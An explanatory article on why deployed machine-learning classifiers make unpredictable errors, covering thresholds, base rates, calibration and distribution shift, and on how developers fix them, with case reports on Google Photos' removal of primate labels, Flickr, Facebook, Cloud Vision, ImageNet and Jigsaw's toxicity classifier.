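# Unpredictable failures of deployed machine-learning classifiers and how developers fix them

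## What a classifier is, how it fails in use, and what developers can change

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a frame of video, to one or more categories from a fixed list. Its developers collect examples that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody has to write a rule for each category. Email services use classifiers to divert spam, social networks use them to find posts that break their rules, and some schools use them to look for guns in camera footage. All of these programs make errors, and some of the errors surprise their developers. In 2015, for example, Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people "gorillas", and Google responded by removing the label. Whether a response like that affects more than the pictures that prompted it depends on which part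 of the system the developer changed.

### From labelled examples to a score

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, an early classifier with 400 light sensors that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how the machine computed a weighted sum of the pixels and chose one class if the sum was positive and the other if it was not. Whenever it put an image in the wrong class, it adjusted the weights slightly. If any set of weights could sort a series of images perfectly, the Perceptron would make only a limited number of mistakes before it sorted them all correctly.

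Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which chain together many such sums and can have millions of weights. Developers still fit the weights by running examples through the network, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. They don't write a description of what a gun looks like.

Even a perfect fit leaves some errors. Hardt and Recht give the example of predicting whether an abalone, a sea snail, is male or female from the number of rings on its shell. When every snail in the population is counted, the best possible rule is to answer "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. That rule is still often wrong, because rings carry little information about sex. Part of any classifier's error may be of this kind, and developers can remove it only by using inputs that contain more information.

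For each input, a modern classifier produces a score for every category in its label set, the fixed list of answers it can give. In a common design, the scores are positive and add up to one. Such a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" will divide its score between the two even when given a photo of a toaster.

A classifier's scores may not be reliable probabilities, even if they add up to one. A classifier is *calibrated* if it is right 90% of the time when its top score is 0.9, and likewise at every other score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of its day were not well calibrated on image and language tasks, though research from 2005 had found that earlier, less accurate networks were well calibrated on two-category tasks. Developers can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the scores using a separate set of labelled data.

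Calibration, however, only describes averages. If a perfectly calibrated classifier scores a thousand inputs at 0.9, about a hundred of its answers will be wrong, and you can't tell from the score which ones. For *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020), researchers calibrated every classifier before looking for confident mistakes, so that they could attribute the ones they found to systematic error rather than inflated scores.

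### From a score to an action

A rule, usually a threshold, turns a classifier's score into an action. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a training page for developers, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both emails go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

The filter is correct when it diverts spam (a true positive) or delivers a legitimate email (a true negative). It can also divert a legitimate email, which is a false positive, or let spam through, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but it also reduces true positives, so more spam gets through. Google warns against using 0.5 as the default threshold when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other or when the category is rare.

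When a classifier looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a gun detector examines a million camera views, one of which contains a gun. Its false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless views on which it raises an alarm, is 1 in 100,000, so it raises about ten false alarms. If it also detects the gun, a guard receives about eleven alarms, of which one is real.

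This detector classified about 99.999 per cent of the views correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, with one error in a million views.

The chance that an alarm the guard receives is real depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is how common guns are in the footage. If the same detector, with the same threshold, is used where 100 views in every million contain a gun, it still raises about ten false alarms per million views, but it now also raises up to 100 real ones. A school therefore can't work out what share of its alarms will be false from the vendor's false-positive rate alone.

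Suppose the developer moves the threshold. The table again uses invented numbers, for 100 million views that contain 100 guns. Its middle row has the same false-positive rate as the example above.

| Threshold | Guns detected | Guns missed | False alarms | False alarms per gun detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 101 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 11 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1.7 |

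The best row depends on how harmful a missed gun is compared with a false alarm, and the classifier has no information about either harm. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the order of the scores. If an umbrella scores 0.97 and a half-hidden pistol scores 0.80, every threshold that catches the pistol also raises an alarm for the umbrella.

### What a test result promises

Before releasing a classifier, developers test it on labelled examples they did not use to train it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. The fraction of test examples the classifier gets wrong estimates its error rate in the population those examples came from.

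*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates how many test examples a developer needs to estimate a classifier's error rate precisely. With *n* examples, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most √(0.25/*n*). To be 95 per cent confident that the measured rate is within one percentage point of the true one, a developer needs about 10,000 examples, or about 15,000 under a stricter formula that does not rely on a large-sample approximation. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples.

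A percentage point is a coarse unit for measuring a gun detector's errors. If the detector raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless views, a test on 10,000 such views will produce no false alarms about nine times in ten. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that, the developer would have to test roughly 300,000 independent harmless views without a false alarm. A test set large enough to rank two classifiers by accuracy can therefore be far too small to measure the errors people will complain about.

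Reusing a test set also weakens the estimate. The textbook's calculation holds for a single classifier chosen without any contact with the test set. If developers compare twenty candidates on the same examples, they may be unable to rule out that at least one got a misleadingly good result. Once they use earlier results to choose a new version, the test set is no longer independent of the classifier. The same problem arises when a team tests one repair after another on the same collection of failures.

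All of this assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test examples. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), deployment often violates this assumption. The usual term is *distribution shift*, which means a difference between the data developers used to build and test a classifier and the data it receives in use. The shift can raise or lower the error rate, and the held-out test doesn't measure that change because it covers only data like its own.

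Shift takes several forms. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. In *label shift*, the categories become more or less common but their members look the same as before, as happened when the gun detector moved to a place with more guns. Inputs can also come from outside the label set, like the toaster. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, attributes shift to biased collection of training examples, changes in the surroundings where the classifier runs, and the arrival of categories missing from the training data. Some gaps in the data are hard to avoid. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points to categories that are too expensive,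 too dangerous or too rare to collect, and all three reasons seem to apply to footage of real gunmen in school corridors.

No method guards against every shift. If the world could change in any way, the pictures might stay the same while every right answer flipped, and the better a classifier had learned the old answers, the worse it would do. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new data relate.

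Developers often cannot measure how well a classifier is performing in use, because the correct answers for its inputs arrive late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that teams commonly watch for changes in the inputs instead, but that such changes do not show whether the classifier has got worse. A real change in the population can also look the same in the data as a fault in the software that prepares the inputs, and they separate the two. In their experiments, on real data with simulated faults, this generally gave better estimates both of current performance and of how much repairing the data would improve it.

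### What "unpredictable" means

A developer may know quite well how often a classifier will be wrong without knowing which inputs it will get wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) describes an experiment with pairs of neural networks that had the same design and training photographs but different random seeds. The seed determines such things as the order in which a network sees its examples. The two networks in a pair had about the same error rate, and they disagreed on about as many new pictures as either got wrong. Disagreements could have ranged from none, if the networks had made identical mistakes, to twice the number either got wrong, if they had shared no mistakes. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same near-equality in 2020 for classifiers trained on separate data, including decision trees.

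In a task with two categories, that result would mean that the two networks have half their mistakes in common. With more categories this calculation is less exact, because two networks can give different wrong answers for the same picture. So the error rate stays steady, but many of the individual mistakes depend on a detail that no developer chose for a reason. This happens even in the favourable case, where the new pictures resemble the old ones.

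The kinds of errors a classifier will make are harder to predict than how often it will make them. Test accuracy counts every wrong label as one mistake, whether the program labels a spaniel as a retriever or gives a person an insulting label. Developers who don't check for insulting labels won't see them in the total. Here, "unpredictable" means that the developers' tests did not let them name the failure in advance. Someone might still have thought of it, and in some cases a more varied set of test photographs might have been enough to reveal it.

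An ordinary software bug breaks a rule that someone can write down. If a payroll program pays overtime twice, a programmer can find the faulty line and work out how correcting it will affect every other payslip. A classifier can give a wrong answer while its code runs exactly as written. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that training supplies images and labels but no account of how to get from one to the other. The trained classifier may therefore rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. Ordinary bugs in the data pipeline can look like classifier failures from outside. For example, if a camera update swaps red and blue, the classifier will seem to have deteriorated.

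The people or software that act on a classifier's output can also fail, separately from the classifier. For example, the detector may correctly flag a real gun while the guard is away from the desk. If the detector mistakes a pupil's umbrella for a gun and the guard treats the alarm as proof and draws a weapon on the pupil, both the detector and the guard have failed. A better classifier would have prevented the false alarm, but it would not have corrected the guard's habit of treating alarms as proof.

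### What developers can change

Developers have seven main responses to an error, three of which work on the classifier's inputs or outputs. *Category removal* stops the program from giving a certain label. The model itself usually stays the same, so it may still compute a score for the category, which the product then discards. A *threshold change* moves the score at which the system acts, for one category or for all. A *filter* is a rule or a second model, placed before or after the classifier, that blocks or changes some of its outputs. For example, a rule could silence gun alarms from the camera outside a school theatre's prop store.

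*Retraining* fits all or part of the model again, using examples that the developers have added, corrected or made to count more in training. It is the only one of the seven that normally changes the model's weights, and so the only one that can change what the model has learned.

The other fixes change how people use the classifier. *Human review* has a person check the classifier's score before anyone acts on it. Targets that are rare for the classifier are also rare for the reviewer, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. *Narrowing* restricts the product to the places, users or kinds of input for which the developer has evidence that it works; safety engineers call the permitted conditions an operational domain. *Withdrawal* takes the product out of use.

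Anyone who wants to know what a fix has achieved can put four questions to it.

1. Does it correct the reported input?
2. Does it correct close variants of that input?
3. Does it correct other errors with the same cause?
4. Does it create new errors?

Suppose the gun detector raised an alarm over a black umbrella in a corridor. A developer can check the reported input by running the same frame through the detector again. They can also film close variants in an afternoon, such as the same umbrella at another angle, in worse light, or in someone else's hand.

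Other errors with the same cause are much harder to test for, because someone must first guess the cause. The test needs tripods and clarinets if the detector responds to any long dark object held at hip height, but other objects in the same corridor if something about that corridor triggers the error. To find new errors, developers have to retest everything the detector used to get right, especially the real guns, which are the rarest items in the test set. A fix *generalises* if it also removes errors with the same cause on inputs the developer never collected, without adding comparable errors elsewhere.

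A developer can know part of what some fixes will do without testing them. Removing the gun category stops all gun alarms, true and false. Raising the threshold above the umbrella's score is certain to stop the false alarm on that frame, but it also stops alarms for any real gun that scored below the new threshold. Retraining may not correct even the frame that prompted the complaint, so the developer has to run that frame through the classifier again to find out.

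## Case reports: image-labelling software and the removal of categories

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a web developer, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos, an app that Google had released the month before. The app had sorted the pictures by subject. It had labelled his brother's graduation correctly, but it had labelled a series of photos of Alciné and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorilla". He complained to Google on Twitter. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), the company resolved the matter within 14 hours.

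### What Google said and what it changed

Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, gave the company's first explanation in a Twitter reply to Alciné. According to The Guardian Nigeria, he said that image recognition had trouble with obscured faces and with different skin tones and lighting, and that Google's software used to tag people of all races as dogs for similar reasons. On the Monday he said Google would stop using the label but was still clearing up the search results, so the 14 hours may not cover the whole repair. Rappler quotes him promising longer-term work, including a list of words to be careful about in photos of people and better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

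Eight years later, The New York Times published another account of the cause in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said that the training data contained too few photos of Black people, and that Google had missed the problem because it hadn't asked enough employees to try the feature before release. Their account and Zunger's could both be true, since a classifier trained on few dark-skinned faces may well perform worst on them in poor light. But the two accounts suggest somewhat different repairs, because adding photos of Black people would address the shortage but might do little to help the classifier recognise a face half hidden behind a hand.

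The fix visible to users was the removal of labels. The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) reports that WIRED magazine tested Google Photos with more than 40,000 pictures of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Google confirmed to WIRED that it had removed the terms from searches and image tags because of the 2015 incident.

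Searches for baboons, gibbons and orangutans still returned results. New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) reports that searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys also worked if the searcher left out the word "monkey". This suggests that Google had blocked particular words and that the underlying model could still tell primates apart. Among Google's other products, Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, a labelling service sold to businesses, correctly identified gorillas, but Google Lens, a camera app that names objects, did not.

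The New York Times ran a smaller test of four companies' photo services in 2023, using 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple Photos gave similar results, except that a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape with the word printed on it. Both apps could find lemurs. Amazon Photos returned a range of primates in a search for gorillas, and Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals.

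Baboons and orangutans had therefore disappeared from Google's results since 2018. The collection of 44 images was small, but a Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or an ape, which suggests that Google had widened the block. The newspaper also tested Lens with a photo of a gorilla. Lens did not name the animal, but its "visual matches" were photos of other gorillas. Apple declined to comment on the absence of primates from its own results.

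### Two ways to remove a label

Developers can remove a label in more than one way, and the choice affects what users see. For example, a hypothetical classifier has three labels and is given two photos, one of a person, which it mislabels, and one of a real gorilla.

| Photo | Gorilla | Person | Dog | Result if the label is hidden | Result if the classifier chooses among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
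| Misread person | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | nothing | "person", 0.60 |
| Real gorilla | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | nothing | "person", 0.60 |

In the first method, the classifier assigns a label as before, but the product hides the label if it is "gorilla", so both photos come back unlabelled.

In the second, the developer removes "gorilla" before the classifier picks a label and rescales the other scores so that they add up to one. The photo of the misread person now scores 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60 for "person", so it is labelled correctly. The photo of the gorilla also scores 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60 for "person", so a confident, correct answer becomes wrong. The two photos now have the same scores, and no later step that uses only those scores can tell them apart.

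The original scores for the real gorilla and the person were quite different, so a threshold could have separated them. If the product showed "gorilla" only above 0.80, the gorilla would keep its label and the person would not be given an insulting one. But the classifier might score another person at 0.85, and a threshold high enough to be safe for everyone may leave few gorillas with a label.

Choosing among the remaining labels can also replace one offensive label with another. If the misread photo had scored 0.30 for dog and 0.20 for person, the product would have returned "dog" at 0.60. Zunger mentioned people being tagged as dogs, so this could happen in practice.

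A search for "gorilla" returns nothing under either method, so the 2018 and 2023 tests don't show which one Google used. Neither newspaper reported whether the gorilla pictures appeared in a search for people. Google also removed the terms from the search box, a separate block that stops users from searching for the label regardless of what the classifier has computed.

### Whether the block still holds

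Nobody appears to have published a dated test of ape and monkey searches in Google Photos in 2025 or 2026. The New York Times' 2023 test seems to be the latest, so it is uncertain whether the block is still in place.

The search has changed a good deal since then. In May 2024 Google announced Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures. PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* dates its early release to September 2024 and describes a pause in June 2025, when Google's project manager said that the feature's speed and quality were not good enough. Google then built its older search into the new one. Google's help page *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* explains that a search first shows quick results, and that Gemini keeps working in the background if the question is complicated. Mangalam (2026), in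 *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*, reports that users who have opted into Ask Photos can now also switch to the classic search from the results page.

A block on the old labels might not carry over to Gemini, which can describe a picture without choosing from a fixed list of categories. To test this, one could search for "gorilla" in both modes, in a library that contains gorillas, and for an uncontroversial animal as a comparison.

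*Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, June 2026) reports user complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A category block still in place would explain this, but so would the feature's general unreliability, since the same users said it also failed to find text inside images.

Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) reports that one user got no results for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints" in either Ask Photos or classic search, while "hemp" brought up the cannabis pictures. If that user is right, Google Photos still blocks some searches by word, and a synonym still gets around the block, much as "capuchin" did in 2018. This is not evidence that "gorilla" is still blocked.

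### Flickr and Facebook

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, had this problem before Google. It introduced automatic tags in May 2015, and within two weeks users were complaining. The software had tagged a portrait of a Black man, by the photographer Corey Deshon, "ape" and "animal", and had given the same tags to a photo of a white woman in face paint. Two photos can't support CNNMoney's (2015) conclusion that the algorithm wasn't considering skin colour. A classifier could misread Black people a hundred times as often as white people and still produce one example of each.

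Flickr did not say what caused the errors. It said that it was working on a fix and that users could help the system learn by deleting wrong tags. On 20 May, Burgett (2015) noted in *Flickr faces backlash after new system tags concentration camps ‘jungle gyms’* that the word "ape" seemed to have disappeared from the software's vocabulary. PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing ‘Racist’ Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled ‘Ape’* reported that "ape" was gone from Deshon's portrait but "animal" was still there. On 21 May, CNNMoney reported that the errors on both portraits had been corrected.

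The same software tagged photos of concentration camps, including Dachau, as "sport" and "jungle gym". Removing a category is a poor fix for this error. "Ape" is an insult on any photo of a person, and most users can do without the tag, but "jungle gym" is offensive on only a few photos. Deleting it would make playground pictures harder to find and leave "sport" in place. A proper fix would require the software to recognise a memorial, or at least to detect when it should not apply a tag.

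Burgett reported on 20 May that "sport" no longer appeared on the camp photos, but CNNMoney wrote a day later that the camp errors remained. By December, CNNMoney was reporting in *Flickr labeled photos with racist and offensive tags* (2015) that Flickr had fixed the issues, though it described no test. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind such products, was doubtful about fixing this kind of error one case at a time. He told WNYC that people would have to explain specific mistakes to the machine, with thousands or millions of examples, before it could catch all the different types.

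In 2021, Facebook users who watched a video of Black men in confrontations with white civilians and police officers got an automatic prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The Daily Mail had posted the video in June 2020. Mediaite's *Facebook Apologizes for AI Labeling Video of Black Men* quotes the company's apology for "an unacceptable error". Facebook disabled the entire topic recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021).

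Disabling the feature stopped good recommendations along with bad ones. It also blocked labels that nobody had complained about yet, which is sensible if a company doesn't know why its software failed. But with the prompts gone, people outside Facebook couldn't tell whether the classifier still made the mistake.

### Cloud Vision: a higher threshold and a broader label

Google made two different kinds of change to Cloud Vision in 2020. The first, in April, followed an experiment by AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that Cloud Vision labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a hand-held thermometer "gun", and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". The pandemic had suddenly made these thermometers common, but they were probably rare in training photos.

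The group's second comparison is more informative because it used a single picture, whereas two different pictures can differ in many ways besides skin colour. The group laid a salmon-coloured patch over a dark-skinned hand holding the thermometer, and the label changed from "gun" to "monocular". In that picture, at least, changing the colour of the hand was enough to change the software's label.

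AlgorithmWatch suggested that dark-skinned people had probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data. Google's Tracy Frey apologised but said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher in Delft who tried several images herself, thought it might be a case of inaccuracy without statistical bias. The overlay result is consistent with her view, because it shows that colour mattered in one image, while a claim of bias is about how often errors occur across many images. AlgorithmWatch's article gives no such figures.

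Google adjusted the confidence scores, and by 6 April the "gun" label had gone from the picture. In a later article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reports that the service now shows "gun" only when its confidence is very high. This is in effect a higher threshold. Unlike the gorilla block, it keeps the category, but it misses some real guns, and nobody outside Google knows how many.

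Kayser-Bril tested Cloud Vision again after a Berlin lawyer complained that his iPhone had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". (The iPhone's labels were erratic in general, and had also put a white colleague's children under "Animal".) When Kayser-Bril put a dark overlay on the skin of cartoon characters, Cloud Vision labelled most of them animals instead of humans. Cartoons are an odd test, and this one didn't involve guns, but the result suggests that skin colour still affected the service's labels after the first repair. This is unsurprising, because raising the threshold for "gun" doesn't change how the model responds to skin colour.

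The other change came earlier, in February 2020, when Google withdrew the labels "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision. The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020) reported that the service would return "person" for everyone. Google told VentureBeat that a person's gender cannot be inferred from appearance, and that the labels conflicted with its principle against reinforcing unfair bias.

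VentureBeat also cited a University of Colorado study of services from Amazon, Microsoft and other companies. The services were more than 95% accurate for cisgender men and women (people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth), but misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time. They were wrong every time about people with no gender identity, because the only available labels were "man" and "woman".

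More photos would not solve that problem, because the pictures don't contain the necessary information. The broader label "person" is a good permanent answer because it is true of everybody. A broader label would not have worked for Google Photos, since "animal" and "primate" are hardly better than "gorilla" on a portrait, as Flickr and Facebook found out. But a human being can tell a person from a gorilla at a glance, so those pictures do contain the information, and a better classifier could use it.

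### Removing categories from ImageNet

Developers can also remove a category before training a classifier. Researchers have trained many image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. ImageNet took its category names from WordNet, a database of English words, and some of those names were slurs. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues reviewed the 2,832 categories in ImageNet's "person" branch and marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. They judged that only 158 of the rest described something a photo can readily show, which excludes facts such as whether someone is in debt.

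The stated causes were an outdated vocabulary, an attempt to find pictures for every word in it, and unequal representation of groups in the pictures. Removing categories deals with the first two. A classifier trained on the reduced collection can't output the deleted words, but one trained on the old collection still can until someone retrains or replaces it. The removal probably had a modest effect on everyday practice, since the part of ImageNet that researchers use most has 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people.

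If a developer had trained the three-label classifier without gorillas, it would still have split its score for a photo of a gorilla between "person" and "dog", as the cat-and-dog classifier did with the toaster.

### When removal is worth its cost

Google defended its block in 2023 by saying that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded the company's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, had supported removing the label, "at least for a while". She argued to The New York Times that people seldom need to label a gorilla, while the error perpetuates a harmful stereotype. She pointed out that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will happen to somebody.

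Rough arithmetic supports her. Before restoring the label, Google might require 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten million photos of people would receive it. Google would then have to test about 30 million independent photos of people without a mistake, by the same calculation as for the gun detector's false alarms. If users uploaded a billion photos of people a day, an error rate of one in ten million would still produce 100 insulting labels a day. Removing the label takes hours and needs no such test, because the software can then no longer apply it.

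Most users lose little when a category is removed, though in 2019 someone complained on Apple's support forum that the phone couldn't find monkeys. The stronger objection is that the model may be no better at distinguishing the images it mislabelled. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked how anyone could trust the software in other settings if companies leave such problems unsolved. One person who had worked at Google told The New York Times that, years after the Photos incident, a Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google fixed the problem before release. The camera may well have used a different model, so this was not necessarily the same fault, but deleting a word from Photos could not have prevented it.

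Retraining has problems of its own. When Google wanted more dark-skinned faces for an Android face-recognition feature in 2019, the contractors collecting the scans reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

Removal also makes progress hard to see. Google says it has since diversified its image collections, and Ordóñez suspects that Google and Apple could now tell people from apes but don't want to risk their reputations on it. Both claims are plausible, but users can't check either while the label stays hidden. Removing the label was clearly right on the first day, when the cause was unknown and people were seeing a grave insult on their screens. It is a much weaker permanent fix, because it gives nobody outside the company a reason to believe that the fault is gone.

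### Missing error rates and hidden causes

None of these case reports includes an error rate. Alciné reported the photos he saw, but nobody outside Google knows how many other photos of Black people the app labelled that week, or how many of those labels were wrong. Whether an error is reported also depends on who notices it and how offensive it is. The cases between 2015 and 2021 therefore can't show whether such errors became rarer, or whether one company made fewer than another.

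In the follow-up tests, WIRED used 40,000 pictures of animals. These showed how the software handled real gorillas, but the original error involved people. Measuring that error would require many photos of people with different skin tones in different lighting, and the gorilla score for each photo before the block hides it. Researchers have been able to audit face-analysis products by skin tone because those products return their results.

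The causes are even harder to establish from outside. For Apple's and Google's labels, Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced training photos, racist tagging by labellers, and models not optimised for fairness as possible causes, and concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. An outsider can recolour a hand in a photo and see whether the label changes, but only the company can test whether a shortage of training photos caused the error, because that requires adding the missing photos, retraining its model and counting the mistakes.

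## Case reports: filters that judge text, images and accounts

Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes software for online discussions, built a classifier that scored comments for rudeness. It gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw's researchers traced the error to a shortage of harmless training comments containing words like "gay". They tested this explanation by adding such comments, retraining the classifier and counting its mistakes again.

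### Why harmless sentences scored as toxic

Jigsaw's Perspective service scores comments for toxicity. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) write that The New York Times uses Perspective, and that the service tends to score comments too high when they contain words such as "woman" or "gay".

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) give the clearest account of the cause in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They studied a research model that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. People had labelled each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion.

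The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share holds throughout, 100,000 comments would include 500 with the word "gay". About 290 of those, or 58%, would be toxic, which is about six times the rate for all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) found a similar share by direct count, with 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" in the published data being toxic.

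This can happen even if every comment was labelled correctly. Editors on talk pages often used "gay" as an insult and seldom used it to describe themselves, so the word was good evidence of toxicity there, but it isn't on a site where gay people talk about their lives. The network could in principle have learned to use the surrounding words to tell an insult from a description, but Dixon and colleagues argue that it had too few harmless examples to do so.

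Other words had the same problem to different degrees. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments, and "atheist" was slightly less common.

### Adding the missing comments

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and identified the ones with the most lopsided data. For each of those, they added harmless text until the share of toxic examples matched the share in the whole collection. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length.

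Harmless comments containing these words were rare, which had caused the problem, so the researchers instead took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, assuming they would not be toxic. People who checked 1,000 passages judged 99.5% of them non-toxic.

The researchers compared three versions of the classifier. One used the original data, one used the chosen passages, and the third used 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia to test whether any extra encyclopedia text would have helped. They trained each version ten times to allow for differences between training runs.

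To test the versions, they put identity terms into set phrases, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Because every term appeared in the same phrases, any difference in results between terms had to come from the terms themselves.

Their main measure adds up how far each term's false-positive rate is from the overall rate. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag 40% of harmless phrases containing "gay", 5% of those containing "tall" and 3% of those containing "old", with an overall rate of 16%. The three rates differ from the overall rate by 24, 11 and 13 percentage points, so the classifier scores 0.48. A classifier with the same false-positive rate for every term would score zero, even if that rate were very high.

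| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of false-positive gaps | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of false-negative gaps | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC), set phrases | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC), ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The chosen passages reduced the false-positive gaps by 29%, while the random ones didn't help. This is good evidence that the shortage of harmless examples helped cause the error.

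These totals presumably add together all ten training runs, since no gap can be larger than 1 and 51 terms can't add up to 74 in a single run. If so, the fix cut the average gap for a term from about 15 percentage points to about 10, which is an improvement but leaves most of the disparity in place.

The last two rows show AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC hardly changed on ordinary comments, so the repair did little damage elsewhere, at least to the overall ranking. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would therefore have seen no reason to prefer the repaired classifier.

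AUC can also hide the problem when it is measured separately for each group. In an invented example from the same paper, a classifier gives higher scores to every comment containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Its AUC is 0.93 within each group but 0.79 when the groups are mixed, because harmless comments about short people outrank toxic comments about tall people. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed testing each group mixed with an equal number of comments from the whole population. On this measure "short" scores 0.79 and the other two groups score 0.84, which identifies "short" as the group with the problem.

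The harm from this error depends on how a website uses the score. If the site removes every comment above a threshold, people who write the word "gay" lose harmless comments. If moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, these people's comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

The experiment shows that the fix worked on close variants of the reported sentence, since the test phrases resembled it, but these set phrases were much simpler than real comments. It provides less evidence about words that nobody had put on the list, such as a new name for a group or an identity term in another language. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that their method needed a person to choose the terms, and hoped to remove that step. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* tried giving some existing examples more weight in training instead of adding new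 ones.

### Later tests, and the end of Perspective

In 2019 Jigsaw's researchers moved from set phrases towards real comments with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*, which introduced a test collection of nearly two million comments, 450,000 of them labelled for the identities they mentioned. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019), still cited toxicity classifiers that flagged "Some people are gay" but not "Some people are straight". They proposed measuring how much a score changes when only the identity word is different.

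HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, covers a wider range of failures. It tests 29 separate abilities, such as recognising when a person quotes a hateful sentence to condemn it, and is based on earlier research and interviews with people from civil-society groups. The tests revealed serious weaknesses in research models and two commercial systems, one of them Perspective. Most of the systems reacted too strongly to particular words and often flagged statements denouncing hate speech.

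These failures resemble the "gay" error, in that a word that often appears in abuse outweighs the rest of the sentence. Adding harmless sentences about gay people to the training data would not necessarily help, though, because a classifier also needs examples of people arguing against abuse, which contain the abuse itself.

Researchers have since run HateCheck on large language models. The models generally classified explicit hate correctly but had much more trouble when the answer depended on context. Giving them a different definition of hate speech changed which cases they got wrong more than it changed their overall results.

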